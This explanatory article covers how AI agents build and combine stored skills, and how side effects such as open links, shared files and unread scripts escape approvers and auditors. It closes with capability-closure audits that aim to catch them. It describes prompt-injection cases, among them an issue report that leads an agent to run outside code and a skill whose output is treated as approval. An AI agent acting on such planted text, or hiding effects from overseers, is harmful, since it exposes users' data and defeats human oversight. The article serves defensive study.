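# How AI agents combine learned skills, and how to trace the effects that review misses

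## What learned skills are and how agents build on them

An AI agent is a program in which a language model picks an action, carries it out through other software (a file system, a browser, a mail account), reads the result and picks again until the task is complete. Many agents also store procedures that worked before, so they can reuse them instead of working out the same steps again. Each stored procedure is called a *skill*. People write some skills and install others from outside. A *learned skill* is one that the agent derived from its own experience or training. An agent's *skill library* is the collection of skills it can search and call.

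Skills can call other skills. Every chain of calls ends in *primitive actions*, which are single operations that call no skills, such as reading a file or sending a request. *Composition* means using several skills in one task, either because one calls another or because one uses what another left behind.

The following example is invented, and later sections return to it. An office agent has five skills:

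- `list_files(folder)` reads the names of the files in a folder.
- `collect(folder)` calls `list_files` and packs the folder's contents into an archive.
- `upload(archive)` sends the archive to a storage service and returns a link, which by default anyone can open.
- `share(folder)` calls `collect`, then `upload`.
- `weekly_report(team)` calls `share` and emails the link.

A person approves only `weekly_report("sales")`.

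### The four parts of a skill

*SoK* (Jiang, Li and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the field, defines a skill as a four-part tuple, S = (C, π, T, R).

C, the applicability condition, takes the agent's observations and goal and returns yes or no, depending on whether the skill fits. Real systems often compute a score and apply a threshold. The policy π takes the observations and the history so far and returns the next step. T, the termination condition, determines whether the skill has finished, successfully or not. R, the interface, consists of the skill's name, the parameters it accepts and the type of result it returns. For `weekly_report`, C holds when someone asks for a team's report, π is "call `share`, then email the link", T holds once the email has been sent or the attempt has failed, and R is the name together with the parameter `team`.

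A skill needs all four parts. Without C, the agent has no basis for choosing the skill. Without π, the skill is only a label. Without T, a caller cannot determine when to resume, so `share` would have no signal that the archive was ready to upload. Without R, the know-how may still exist in the agent, but no other skill or outside program can invoke it.

Skills can be combined because of how the policy π is defined. It returns an element of A ∪ Σ, where A is the set of primitive actions and Σ is the skill library, so a step of a skill can be another skill, whose own steps can also be skills. For example, `share` performs no primitive actions itself and only calls other skills.

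The tuple describes a logical interface, so its parts need not all be in the stored file. Song and Wei (2026) point out in *More Skills, Worse Agents?* that for skills made of written instructions, three of the four parts belong to the agent. The file holds a name, a description and a body of text, while the model determines when the text applies, how to follow it and when to stop. Reading the file therefore shows the instructions but not the full behaviour.

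Skills differ from tools, plans and ordinary memory. A tool is a single operation with a fixed interface and no decisions inside; Jiang and colleagues compare tools to system calls and skills to library routines. A plan breaks one task into steps and usually lasts only for that session, whereas a skill persists and can be run. Ordinary memory records what happened or what is true, while a skill records how to act. In practice, the line between tools and skills is the least firm of the three. The skill `share(folder)` has a name, one parameter and a result, so it looks just like a tool to the model that calls it and differs only in what is inside.

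### From options to Voyager

The idea is older than language models. In 1999 Richard Sutton, Doina Precup and Satinder Singh proposed *options* for reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which a system learns by trial and reward. An option bundles many small actions into one longer one. It has an initiation set (the situations in which it may start), a policy and a termination condition, and Jiang and colleagues map these directly onto C, π and T. They add R because agents that write code need a name to call, whereas in the options framework a higher-level policy chooses among options implicitly.

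Wang, Xie and colleagues (2023), in *Voyager*, gave the idea its best-known form for language models. Voyager plays Minecraft, a game in which a player gathers materials and crafts them into better tools. It ran on GPT-4 with no further training of the model, so everything it learned sat in a library of JavaScript functions. The loop goes like this:

1. Propose a task. GPT-4 receives the agent's inventory, surroundings and health, along with its past successes and failures, and suggests something new that is not too hard. The prompt rules out tasks such as building, whose success the agent could not read off its own status.
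2. Write code. GPT-4 writes a function for the task, using basic control functions such as `mineBlock` and `craftItem` and whatever older skills look relevant. The prompt asks for generic code that later functions can reuse.
3. Test it. The function runs in the game. Messages from the game ("I need: 2 more planks") and errors from the interpreter go back into the prompt for another attempt. A second GPT-4 instance looks at the agent's state and judges whether the task succeeded. After four rounds without success the agent moves on to another task.
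4. Store it. A function that passes goes into the library. GPT-3.5 writes a short description, and the library files the function under an embedding of that description (a list of numbers that places texts of similar meaning close together).
5. Retrieve it. For a new task GPT-3.5 drafts a rough suggestion of how to proceed, and the library returns the five skills whose descriptions come closest to that suggestion and the current feedback from the game.
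6. Call it from new code. In one of the prompts' examples, `mineCobblestone` looks for a wooden pickaxe in the inventory and, if there is none, calls `craftWoodenPickaxe`.

The library helped most where tasks built on one another. Voyager reached wooden and stone tools about as fast with the library as without it. Iron tools took an average of 21 rounds of prompting with the library and 29 without it. One of the three runs with the library reached diamond tools, while none of the runs without it did. On four unseen tasks in a new world, the full agent averaged 18 to 21 rounds per task, compared with 26 to 36 for the version without a library. Each average comes from three runs, so the direction of these differences is more reliable than their size.

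Two details of the design are harmless in Minecraft but matter to anyone who inspects such an agent. The check in step 3 covers only whether the task was completed, so a function that collected the cobblestone but destroyed a village on the way would pass. Wang and colleagues also instruct the model that writes the skill descriptions not to mention helper functions, so the descriptions the agent uses to find skills are deliberately incomplete.

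### How current agents acquire and package skills

Written instructions are now the most visible form of learned skill. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, published a format for them in 2025, and OpenAI adopted the same convention for its coding agent Codex. Each skill is a folder containing a file called SKILL.md, which gives a name and a one-line description, followed by instructions. The folder may also hold scripts, templates and reference documents. The agent first sees only the names and descriptions, then loads the instructions for the skill it chooses. In *SkillsBench*, Li, Liu and colleagues (2026) counted 2,014,000 such skills in public sources, compared with about 37,000 in an earlier snapshot from January 2026. They removed duplicates within each source but not across sources, so the true number is lower. Of the roughly 767,000 skills they could download, 60 per cent consisted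 of only the SKILL.md file. The count does not show how many of the skills were written by agents.

A skill that an agent distils from its own tool calls is naturally written as code. *SkillCraft* (Chen, Gai and colleagues, 2026) gave models four functions to save, fetch, list and run such skills. The agent first looks for a stored skill that fits its task. If none does, it solves the task with ordinary tools, turns the successful sequence into a function with parameters, runs that function and saves it if it passes a check. Like Voyager's critic, the check tests whether the skill works. It rejects code that does not parse, returns error reports when a run fails, and flags a skill as useless if, for example, more than half of its output fields are empty, zero or "Unknown".

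Skills can also be stored in a model's weights. Jiang and colleagues include in this group AgentTuning and FireAct, which fine-tune a language model on records of agents at work. These skills have no separate text to read. An inspector can analyse code without running it and can at least read instructions, but the only direct way to learn what a trained policy does is to run it.

*Skill1* (Shi, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes a mixed form. It stores each skill in a library as text, with a strategy and a description of the situations it suits, and uses reinforcement learning to train a single model that searches the library, picks a skill, acts on it and writes new ones. A new skill enters the library only if the task that produced it succeeded. When the library is full, the system drops skills that have a poor record and that the agent has seldom selected.

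### Why reuse pays, and where it stops paying

An agent that works tool by tool passes every intermediate result through the language model as text. The text costs money and fills the model's context, the limited span of material it can take into account at once. A code skill passes the same results along in variables, and the model sees only what comes out at the end. (This is also why a person who reads the agent's transcript sees less of what happened in between.)

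Chen and colleagues measured the saving on 126 tasks. They compared agents without skills, agents whose skills could call only tools ("flat" below), and agents whose skills could also call other skills, up to ten levels deep. Each cell shows the share of tasks solved and the average number of tokens, the word fragments that models read and write.

| Model | No skills | Flat skills | Nested skills |
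|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 87%, 1.23M | 90%, 0.26M | 79%, 0.60M |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 94%, 1.36M | 96%, 0.40M | 96%, 0.63M |

Flat skills cut token use by 79 and 71 per cent without lowering success rates. Token use fell less with other models, and by only 11 per cent with MiniMax-M2.1. The tasks favour reuse by design, since each repeats the same sub-task over several items, so savings should be smaller for an agent with more varied work.

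Nesting reversed part of the gain, and for GPT-5.2 it reduced success below the level without any skills. In one failure, a low-level skill that looked up dog breeds returned empty fields for a rare breed. The skill above it crashed when it tried to process an empty field, which caused the top-level skill for compiling an encyclopedia to fail too. Individual skills in the nested setting still ran without error 95 to 99 per cent of the time, so a library can fail as a whole even when each skill looks sound. The office agent uses the nested setting, since `weekly_report`, `share` and `collect` could not exist in the flat one.

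Skills can also transfer between models. On eight hard tasks, Claude and three other models succeeded in every run using skills that Claude wrote, with token savings of 54 to 81 per cent. Skills written by MiniMax often increased token use, whichever model used them. An agent may thus run routines derived from another model's experience.

Adding skills to a library can make an agent perform worse. Song and Wei took tasks for which they knew a helpful skill, then added other skills to the library. At 202 skills, the pass rate had fallen by 21 percentage points, averaged over two Claude models, and they attribute 14 of those points to skill selection. In one task about counting coins in a video, a skill for extracting video frames had a description that matched the request better than the helpful skill's did, and the agent chose it in all 26 runs. Across tasks, though, the larger change was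 in how often the agent used no skill at all, which rose from 12 to 38.5 per cent of runs, while runs that involved an unhelpful skill made up about 9 per cent.

Li (2026), in *When Single-Agent with Skills Replace Multi-Agent Systems and When They Fail*, tested libraries of 5 to 200 skills and found that selection accuracy held steady up to a critical size, then dropped steeply. Accuracy was also lower when skills had similar descriptions. *How Well Do Agentic Skills Work in the Wild* (2026) reports a substantial drop in performance when agents must decide which skills to load and find the good ones among distractors. So it is hard to predict from a request which skills a task will use, even for someone who knows the whole library.

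### Whether skills that agents write for themselves help

SkillsBench is the main test of whether skills raise success. Its current version has 87 tasks in fields from finance to natural science, each with a fixed program that checks the result. Li and colleagues tested 18 pairings of a model with a harness, the software that connects the model to its tools. For each pairing, they ran every task three times with curated skills, which people had selected and vetted, and three times without them. Curated skills raised the average pass rate by 16.6 percentage points, from 33.9 to 50.5 per cent. All 18 pairings improved, by between 4.1 and 25.7 points.

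By contrast, skills that the agents wrote for themselves lowered pass rates by 8.1, 11.3 and 11.5 points on the three pairings tested, compared with using no skills. Jiang and colleagues cite results from the benchmark's first version, released in February 2026, in which curated skills raised pass rates by 16.2 points and self-generated ones lowered them by only 1.3. The larger losses are not evidence of a decline, because the benchmark's tasks have changed between versions. *Evolve Where It Matters* (2026), which uses the current 87 tasks, warns against comparing results with those from earlier task sets.

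In the later version, one session reads the task and writes skills for it under an explicit instruction not to solve the task. A fresh session then has to solve it with those skills alone. Li and colleagues read a sample of the runs to find out what went wrong. In 10 of the 12 Codex and Gemini CLI runs they examined, the agent never opened the new skills, so the content of the skills cannot explain those results. In some Claude Code runs, writing the skills used up effort needed to solve the task. Some of the self-written skills that agents did use contained confidently stated errors.

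Voyager, SkillCraft and Skill1 reverse this order. Their agents solve a task first and then store only what worked. All three report positive results. Shi and colleagues report 97.5 per cent success on ALFWorld, a text simulation of household chores, against 90.8 per cent for the best comparable method that trains the model without a skill library. Their method trains the model and fills the library at the same time, so the figure combines the effects of both, and ALFWorld is far narrower than an office. The order of solving and storing probably explains much of the disagreement with SkillsBench, though none of these experiments isolates its effect. If so, the learned skills that remain in working agents will mostly be ones that passed a test of whether they worked.

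### Effects and oversight

Such a test looks at the result that someone asked for, but a skill can also do other things. An *effect* is any change or disclosure that a skill causes outside its return value, such as a written file, a sent message or a changed permission. A *call chain* is the sequence of skills and primitive actions that one top-level call sets off. A *downstream effect* is an effect that occurs in a later or deeper step than the one a person reviewed. *Human oversight* means that a person can find out what an agent is about to do or has done, judge it, and stop or correct it. It includes approving a run beforehand, watching it, and auditing it afterwards.

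For `weekly_report("sales")` the chain and its effects look like this:

| Step | Skill | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | `weekly_report` calls `share` | none yet |
| 2 | `share` calls `collect` | none of its own |
| 3 | `collect` calls `list_files` | none; the file names are a return value |
| 4 | `collect` packs the folder | a new archive on disk |
| 5 | `share` calls `upload` | a copy at the storage service, and a link that anyone can open |
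| 6 | `weekly_report` sends the email | a message in the recipients' inboxes |

The person who approved the call most likely had step 6 in mind. The archive, the outside copy and the open link are downstream effects. The link also shows why the definition excludes return values. The address that `upload` returns to `share` is text that changes nothing, but strangers' ability to open it is an effect that lasts after the run ends. That access comes from a default setting of the storage service, so none of the five skills may contain a line of code that makes the link public.

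Suppose that in an earlier run the agent packed and uploaded a folder step by step, the user was satisfied, and the agent saved the steps as `share`. The skill would have passed every check described so far and entered the library, since the code runs, the output is complete and the recipient gets a working link.

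## How effects drop out of the reviewer's view

Suppose the approval screen for the office agent shows only `weekly_report("sales")` and a button. The approver cannot object to the open link, because the screen does not show it. An auditor, who reads the skills beforehand or the logs afterwards, may miss it too. The language model may also miss it, even though it started the chain and users may later ask it what the agent did. Composition can hide an effect in seven ways, and one chain can involve several of them.

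### Nesting

A person who approves a top-level call also approves everything beneath it. If each skill makes three calls and the chain is four levels deep, the top skill calls three others, those call nine, and those call 27. Each of the 27 performs three primitive actions, so approving the top-level call approves 3^4 = 81 primitive actions. In general, b calls per skill and d levels give b^d primitive actions.

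Real chains are less regular. `weekly_report` also has four levels, but its skills make only one or two calls each, so it ends in four primitive actions: reading the file names, packing the archive, sending it to the storage service and sending the email. Jiang and colleagues describe a skill that deploys a web application. It calls skills that set up a database, configure a server and run tests, and these call others that alter the database's structure or write the server's configuration file. An approver who reads only "deploy" does not see any of these calls.

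Permission settings can remove prompts that would otherwise appear while an agent works. Anthropic explains in its documentation for Claude Code, its coding agent, that a skill's file can list tools the agent may use without asking. This permission lasts until the user sends the next message. The list can include a script stored with the skill, which then runs without a prompt. Anthropic therefore advises users to review a project's skills before trusting its folder, "since a skill can grant itself broad tool access".

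A skill in Claude Code can also run in a subagent, a separate agent with its own context that returns a summary to the main conversation. If the subagent runs in the background, the session's checkpoints do not include its edits, so rewinding the session does not undo them. A user may therefore read a short summary, rewind the session and still have the changed files.

### Interfaces that leave out effects

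The interface of `upload` shows only that an archive goes in and a link comes out, so a reviewer can't tell from it whether only one colleague can open the link.

Older planning systems had a place to record an action's effects. Jiang and colleagues point to STRIPS and PDDL, two formal languages for automated planning, in which the entry for each action lists the conditions it needs and the facts it changes. An entry for `upload` could list that anyone can open the link. Its author might still forget to write that down, but a reviewer would know where to look for it.

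The Agent Skills specification, which defines the SKILL.md format, has no such field. Besides the name and description, it allows a licence, compatibility notes, free-form metadata and a list of pre-approved tools. The compatibility notes may mention that a skill needs the internet, and the tool list may show that it can run certain commands, but neither shows what the skill will change. An author can put a warning in the description, but Claude Code limits the size of the list of descriptions. When the list is too long, Claude Code first drops the descriptions of the skills that the agent uses least, so the model may never see a warning about a rarely used skill.

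The Model Context Protocol (MCP), an open standard for connecting agents to other software, comes closer. It lets a tool's developer supply four yes-or-no hints: whether the tool only reads, whether its changes are destructive, whether repeating a call is safe, and whether it deals with outside parties. The developer of `upload` could accurately mark it as non-destructive and as dealing with outside parties, since it adds a copy and deletes nothing. The same hints would also be accurate for an upload with a private link.

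The hints are also optional, and the standard requires programs to distrust them unless they come from a trusted server. In a March post, Model Context Protocol (2026) reported that many servers omit the hints and that no client program displayed them in its approval prompts.

A name can also make an effect sound routine. *Practice Makes Unsafe* (2026) describes a test in which a user asks a coding agent for a Git hook, a script that the version-control system Git runs automatically at certain points. The user wants the hook to read local settings files, send their contents to a team server, and become "the standard convention". A later request is for the "standard Git hooks", including "house config-sync". Someone approving the later request would have to know about the earlier one to realise that the hook sends settings files, which can contain passwords, to another machine.

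### Old defaults in new tasks

A stored skill keeps choices that suited the task it came from. Suppose the office agent saved `share` after sending out photographs of a staff party, for which an open link was fine. The skill has no parameter for access, so when `weekly_report` later uses it to share sales figures, nobody has to decide again whether the link should be open.

Some products record such choices on purpose. Claude Code has a command that gets a project's software running from a clean start and saves what worked, including the installation commands and environment settings, as a skill. Other agents working on the project then follow that skill. Anthropic recommends running the command again when the launch process changes. But if one of the saved settings happened to point to a live customer database, later agents would connect to it too, and Anthropic's advice would not call for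 a rerun because the launch process would not have changed.

*Your Agent May Misevolve* (2025) documents a case in which a stored shortcut became a security flaw. In the first task, a user asked for a function to check whether a web address belonged to a given domain. The agent wrote a tool that tested whether the host name ended with the domain's name. This works for ordinary addresses, but it also wrongly matches `malicious_example.com` to `example.com`. In a second task, where security mattered, the agent reused the tool unchanged on a list that included an address at `malicious_example.com`.

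The tool only returns true or false, so it has no effects of its own. The harm comes when another skill acts on the answer, for example by redirecting a visitor to a hostile site. An auditor who looked only for skills that write files or send data would miss this tool.

### Shared state

One skill can affect another without calling it. It may write a file, change a setting or leave an account logged in, and the other skill may later use that file, setting or login. *Benign in Isolation, Harmful in Composition* (Xie, Du and colleagues, 2026) therefore treats two skills as connected whenever one's output or side effect influences the other's input, the decision to run it or the agent's judgement of it. A diagram of function calls would miss many of these connections.

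In the office example, `collect` leaves an archive on disk. Suppose the agent also has a backup skill that copies every new archive to a company server each night. The sales figures then become available to everyone with access to that server. The log of `weekly_report` ends when the email goes out, and the log of the backup begins hours later with an instruction to copy new files. Each log is complete, but neither shows that running `weekly_report` led to the sales figures being copied to the server.

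Agents routinely create such leftovers. *CUAWright* (2026) reports that an agent running on GPT-5.6 Sol saved at least one executable file in 89 of the tasks (84.8 per cent) in OSWorld 2, a benchmark of work on a computer. The agent created 776 such files in all.

When to check for harm depends on the effect. *Safety in Self-Evolving Agents* (2026) lists reports, settings files, database rows, workflow templates and stored skills among the things that can outlast a run and influence later ones. Some violations, such as the open link, are visible as soon as the agent creates the object. Others appear only when the object is used. The archive was harmless until the backup ran, so an inspection straight after `weekly_report` would have found nothing wrong.

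### Links that exist only in the model's context

Sometimes the only connection between two skills is text that the model read. Li, Fu and colleagues (2026) call the step from one skill's output to the agent's next choice an *agent-mediated handoff* in *Detecting Insecure Compositions of Clean Agent Skills via Capability-Flow Graph Analysis*. The agent checks permission for each skill separately, but not for the combination.

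Their main example involves two skills from ClawHub, a public marketplace for agent skills, which had labelled both clean. One inspects projects and issue reports on the code-hosting service GitLab, and the other installs and runs a software project. When the agent used the first skill to inspect a project, instructions in a public issue report consistently led it to run the second on a project named in the report. Anyone who could post an issue could therefore get code to run on the agent's machine, even though neither skill calls the other.

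Xie and colleagues measured more harm from skills in combination than from the same skills alone. They also describe what they call *authorization confusion*, in which one skill reports that a request "appears documented" and the agent later treats this finding as approval. This can happen even if the skill's report contains no instruction.

The same thing could happen in the office. Suppose `weekly_report` is a page of written instructions, so the model reads the result of `share` before it writes the email. The storage service returns the link with a note that the link will expire in seven days unless someone posts it on a web page. If the library contains a skill for publishing pages, the model may use it next. An auditor could read both skills in full and find no reference from one to the other.

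### Scripts that the model does not read

An agent can run a script from a skill's folder without reading the code. Anthropic's documentation for these folders, *Agent Skills*, says that Claude runs the script through the command line and receives only the output, and that "the script code itself never enters context". For example, a script that checks a form may return only "Validation passed".

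If that script also sent a copy of the form to an outside server, the model could report only that validation had passed, because it would not know about the copy. The model has access to the folder and can open the script, but the normal procedure does not require it to. The Agent Skills guide to writing scripts describes the help text as the main way an agent learns how to use a script, so an effect that the help text omits is easy to miss.

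In Claude Code, a command in a skill's instructions can run even earlier, before the program passes the text to the model. The text the model receives contains the command's output in place of the command.

When an agent writes a learned skill such as `share` as code, the code is in the model's context during that session. Anthropic describes, in a post on running code with MCP, how agents can save such code as a function for later use. In a later session, the model can call `share` without having its code in context, even though the same agent wrote it earlier.

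Reading the script may not reveal its effects either, because they depend on where it runs. According to Anthropic, skills have no network access when they run through the Claude API, which developers use to build on the model, but in Claude Code they have the same access as any other program on the user's computer. A script that tries to send data out would fail through the API but succeed in Claude Code.

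Finally, a skill may fetch outside content each time it runs, so what runs can differ from what an auditor reviewed. Anthropic warns that even a trustworthy skill can become unsafe this way.

### Records that would restore the view

Different records make the effect visible again in each case.

| How the effect drops out | Who loses sight of it | Record that would restore it |
|---|---|---|
| Nesting | The approver | A log of every call, with the call that set it off |
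| Interface without effects | The approver, and the model when it chooses a skill | A list of each skill's effects, checked against test runs |
| Old default | The approver, and an auditor if the default lies outside the code | The settings in force at each call, such as who can open the link |
| Shared state | An auditor who follows only calls | A log of which skill wrote and which skill read each file, setting or login |
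| Link in the model's context | An approver who judges skills one by one, and an auditor who reads only their files | The text in the model's context before each choice |
| Unread script | The model, and anyone who relies on its account | A copy of the script, with a system log of the files it changed and the connections it opened |
| Content fetched at run time | An auditor who reviewed an earlier version | A copy of what each run fetched |

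A *provenance record* links each effect to the call, the data and the permission that led to it. For the open link, it would show that `upload` created the link, that `share` called `upload` on behalf of `weekly_report`, that the archive came from the sales folder, and that a human had approved only `weekly_report("sales")`. It would also show that the public access came from the storage service's default. *Safety in Self-Evolving Agents* treats provenance as a requirement for objects that outlast a run, and warns against assuming that current systems already meet it.

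Most of these records exist only after the run, so they can help an auditor but not the approver. The approver's best substitute is often the record of an earlier run, which is useful only if the skills, settings and data have not changed in ways that matter. Detailed records also create a privacy risk. Anthropic says one advantage of code is that customers' contact details can pass between two systems without entering the model's context. A log that copied those details in full would store them in one more place, so recording where the data came from and went is safer than recording the data itself.

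### Hidden composition and planted malice

In most of these cases, a reviewer could reasonably accept each skill on its own. Planted malice is different because at least one skill is harmful by itself, so a reviewer who finds it can remove it. Jiang and colleagues report that researchers found 1,184 malicious skills on ClawHub.

With hidden composition, there may be no obvious part to remove. An open link suits a public brochure and packing a whole folder suits a backup, but the trouble in the office comes from using both on sales figures. A rule about permissions can run into the same difficulty. *When Safe Skills Collide* (2026) considers a rule against having permission both to read files and to send data over the network. A skill that only reads files passes, as does one that only sends data, but the two installed together fail.

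An attacker can still exploit hidden composition. In the GitLab case, the hostile text was in an issue report, and both skills were clean. Li, Fu and colleagues compare this to return-oriented programming, in which an attacker builds an attack from fragments of legitimate code already in a program. The Git hook is a mixed case, since the harm began with the user's request and the stored convention then carried it into later work. Scanning skills one at a time is a sensible defence against malicious content planted in a skill, but even if every skill passes, the scans don't show what the skills will do together.

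### How reuse can help an inspector

Stored skills can also make an agent easier to inspect than one that writes new code for every task. An agent that rewrites the sales report's code every week produces 52 versions a year, and any of them might handle the link differently. With a stored `share` skill, an auditor can examine the code once and apply the findings to every run until someone changes that code.

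Jiang and colleagues argue that a skill people have checked in several settings is more reliable than a plan made on the spot. They add that code skills give the same output for the same input, so ordinary software tests work on them. Anthropic makes a similar point about a script that extracts the fields from PDF forms. The model does not see the script's code, but the script handles every form the same way, while a model working through the forms itself might not.

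Repairs spread too, so if someone changes `upload` to make its links private, every skill that calls it benefits. People can also attach controls to a named skill. Claude Code lets a skill's author prevent the model from starting it on its own, and Anthropic recommends this for skills with side effects, such as deploying software or sending messages. Code can also enforce fixed rules about where data may go.

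These advantages depend on what the tests cover and on what stays the same. A test that checks only whether a link works will pass whether the link is open or private. The code of `share` can also remain unchanged while the storage service changes its default. Skills made of written instructions benefit less because, as Jiang and colleagues note, they are easy to read but impossible to verify with traditional tests.

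The saving also requires the agent to reuse what it stores. In the *CUAWright* evaluation, the agent ran 192 of the 776 executable files, about a quarter, more than once. For each of the other 584, a reviewer would have had to read new code that ran at most once.

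## Working out what a set of skills can do together

An auditor can examine a stored library of skills before the agent runs any of them. A *capability* is a kind of operation that a skill can perform, such as reading files or sending data over the network. The quickest check is to list each skill's capabilities, combine the lists into one (their *union*), and compare it with the combinations of capabilities that the agent should not have. This check shows what the skills could do together but doesn't predict what the agent will do.

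### The check on the office agent

*When Safe Skills Collide* provides a ready-made set of eight labels, with rules for combining them. The labels are reading files, writing files, sending data over the network, accepting network connections, reading environment settings, starting other programs, using credentials and reading system information. The rules forbid ten combinations of these. The paper calls the combination of reading files and sending data "data exfiltration", and the combination of writing files and starting programs "persistent backdoor".

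Going only by the steps in each skill's own code, the office agent's labels look like this:

| Skill | Capabilities |
|---|---|
| `list_files` | reads files |
| `collect` | reads files, writes files |
| `upload` | sends data |
| `share` | none of its own |
| `weekly_report` | sends data (the email) |

No skill breaks a rule by itself, but together the skills in the library can read, write and send data, which matches "data exfiltration". `collect` and `upload` are enough to produce the match.

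Several of these labels could reasonably be different. `upload` has to read the archive to send it, and an auditor who counts that as reading files will find that `upload` fails on its own. `share` has no capabilities if the auditor counts only its own steps, and three if the auditor includes the skills it calls. If `collect` packs the folder by starting the operating system's compression program, it both writes files and starts programs, so an ordinary office routine counts as a persistent backdoor under the rules. The next section covers the separate task of working out labels from code reliably.

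An empty entry can also mean that the labelling tool failed to read the code. *Auditing MCP Servers for Over-Privileged Tool Capabilities* (2026) describes a test on nine deliberately vulnerable MCP servers, which are programs that offer tools to agents through the Model Context Protocol. An analyser that examined the code without running it detected both servers written in Python but none of the seven written in JavaScript, because it could not parse JavaScript properly. A second analyser, which ran the servers, detected all nine.

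Even with perfect labels, the union doesn't record order, data or destination. The office agent gets the same flag whether it shares sales figures or a public brochure, and so does any agent that reads files and sends email. *A Formal Security Framework for MCP-Based AI Agents* (2026) proposes a policy that takes order into account. For every ordered pair of tools, the policy allows, denies or audits using the second after the first in the same run. An office could mark "`collect`, then `upload`" for audit and allow the reverse order. Five skills already need 25 entries, counting each skill followed by itself. The policy would still miss the nightly backup, which copies the archive hours later in a different run.

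### Following the consequences

The union check finds only combinations that someone has already listed as dangerous. Capabilities can also lead to new capabilities over several steps, and the forbidden result may appear only at the end. *Safety is Non-Compositional* (Spera, 2026) models this with a *directed hypergraph*, a network whose arrows can start from several points at once. Each arrow is a rule P → Q, meaning that when every capability in the set P is present, the capabilities in Q become available too. In an ordinary network, each arrow starts from a single point, so showing that two capabilities are needed together requires an artificial extra point.

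"Capability" has a wider meaning here than in the list of eight labels. It can include a result, such as holding an archive of the sales figures. Three rules are enough for the office:

1. {can read the sales folder} → {has a sales archive}
2. {has a sales archive, can upload} → {has an open link to the sales figures}
3. {has an open link to the sales figures} → {outsiders can read the sales figures}

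The *closure* of a starting set A, written cl(A), is everything that the rules eventually make available from A. To compute it, start with C₀ = A. In each round, add the results of every rule whose preconditions are all present:

Cᵢ₊₁ = Cᵢ ∪ {all q in Q, for every rule P → Q with P ⊆ Cᵢ}

Stop when a round adds nothing. With `collect` and `upload` both installed, the computation runs as follows.

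| Round | Rule that fires | What it adds |
|---|---|---|
| Start | none | can read the sales folder; can upload |
| 1 | 1 | has a sales archive |
| 2 | 2 | has an open link to the sales figures |
| 3 | 3 | outsiders can read the sales figures |
| 4 | none that adds anything | nothing, so the computation stops |

With `collect` alone it stops after the archive, because rule 2 also needs the ability to upload. With `upload` alone no rule fires.

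A faster version keeps a counter of each rule's missing preconditions. Each new capability lowers the counters of the rules that need it, and a rule fires when its counter reaches zero. For n capabilities and m rules with at most k preconditions each, the work grows in proportion to n + mk. With 1,000 capabilities and 5,000 rules with three preconditions each, n + mk is 16,000, which is trivial for a computer.

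### The theorem and its practical consequences

Let F be the set of forbidden capabilities. Spera defines a set A as safe when its closure contains nothing in F (cl(A) ∩ F = ∅), and proves that two safe sets can have an unsafe union.

The proof uses three capabilities, u₁, u₂ and f, where f is forbidden, and one rule, {u₁, u₂} → {f}. The closure of {u₁} is {u₁} and the closure of {u₂} is {u₂}, because the rule requires both capabilities. Each set is therefore safe, but their union is unsafe because its closure, {u₁, u₂, f}, contains f. This could not happen if every rule had only one precondition, because anything reachable from the union would already be reachable from one of the two sets.

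For the same reason, testing pairs is not always enough. With the rule {u₁, u₂, u₃} → {f}, each capability and each pair passes, but all three together fail. An auditor should therefore compute the closure of the whole library. If that closure is safe, every smaller selection is safe too, because removing capabilities cannot add anything to a closure.

Spera also studies *minimal unsafe sets*, which are unsafe sets of skills that become safe if any one skill is removed. A library is unsafe exactly when it contains at least one of these sets, so a complete list of them would make later checks simple. But the list can be very long. If a forbidden result needs 20 ingredients, and each ingredient has its own pair of skills, either of which can supply it, there are 2²⁰ minimal unsafe sets, more than a million. An auditor who only wants to check the current library doesn't need the list.

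Two of the paper's mathematical claims do not hold as stated. One is Spera's claim to prove that deciding whether a particular set is minimally unsafe is coNP-complete, which would mean that nobody knows a fast way to do it. But a fast method follows from the paper's own definition. You compute the closure of the set, then compute it again with each member left out in turn, so a set of ten needs 11 closures. Listing *all* the minimal unsafe sets, however, can take very long.

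Spera also claims that capabilities have diminishing returns, meaning that adding one to a larger set never brings more than adding it to a smaller set. The three-capability example contradicts this. Adding u₂ to an empty set brings only u₂, while adding it to {u₁} brings both u₂ and f. The correction matters to an auditor because a skill that added almost nothing when someone approved it can add a great deal after the library has grown. The theorem about unsafe unions doesn't depend on either claim.

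### The same rules in Datalog

Spera (2026), in *Capability Safety as Datalog*, translates the model into Datalog, a rule language from database research. The office rules become:

```
has(read_sales)                  => has(archive)
has(archive) and has(upload)     => has(open_link)
has(open_link)                   => has(outsider_access)
has(outsider_access)             => forbidden
```

A Datalog program starts from given facts and derives everything that follows from them, which is the same as computing the closure. Spera proves that the translation works in both directions for a simple form of Datalog in which rules contain no variables.

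The translation lets an auditor use existing methods to update results and explain them. Spera considers a map of what an agent has acquired through joint rules and what it could still acquire safely, and shows that known database methods can update the parts a change affects without recomputing the whole map. This matters mostly for large libraries that change often, since computing a single closure already takes little time. The program can also list the rules that produced each derived fact and the starting facts they used, so an auditor can trace outsider access back through the link and the archive to `collect` and `upload`. If the storage service changes its default to private links, the auditor can find every conclusion that relied on the old rule.

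### What the model assumes

In Spera's model, an agent that gains a capability, such as an archive or a link, keeps it permanently. Real permissions expire, and *A Formal Security Framework for MCP-Based AI Agents* gives each permission a time limit for that reason. If the agent loses network access before it can read the sales folder, the closure may still include the ability to send the figures out. Permanence also means that adding a skill never makes a library safer in the model. Suppose the office installs a skill that closes every open link after an hour. The closure still contains the open link and the outsider access, because no rule can remove a capability.

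The model also needs a complete set of rules. Rule 2 of the office example holds only because of the storage service's default setting. An auditor who didn't know about that setting would leave the rule out, so the closure would stop at the archive and the audit would find no problem. Links that form in the language model's context are even harder to write as rules, because the language model and the wording can affect whether text from one skill leads the agent to run another. Spera lists learning the rules from records of past runs as an open problem.

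Finally, "safe" means that nothing forbidden is reachable. This is a sensible standard for actions an agent should never be able to take. But an office agent must be able to read files and send some of them to people, so forbidding that combination would stop it from doing its job. Making the forbidden result more specific, such as "outsiders can read the sales figures", helps, but then someone has to write rules that distinguish sales figures from brochures. The model does not cover how likely a result is. It would also miss the faulty address checker described earlier unless a rule recorded what other skills do with a wrong answer.

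Spera acknowledges that the mathematics is old. Researchers already knew from work on Horn clauses (the family of logical rules that includes Datalog) and Petri nets (a way of modelling processes that share resources) that safe sets can become unsafe when joined. Security specialists have for decades studied attackers who combine permissions. Spera's claimed contributions are the application of this mathematics to AI agents and the audit methods built on that application.

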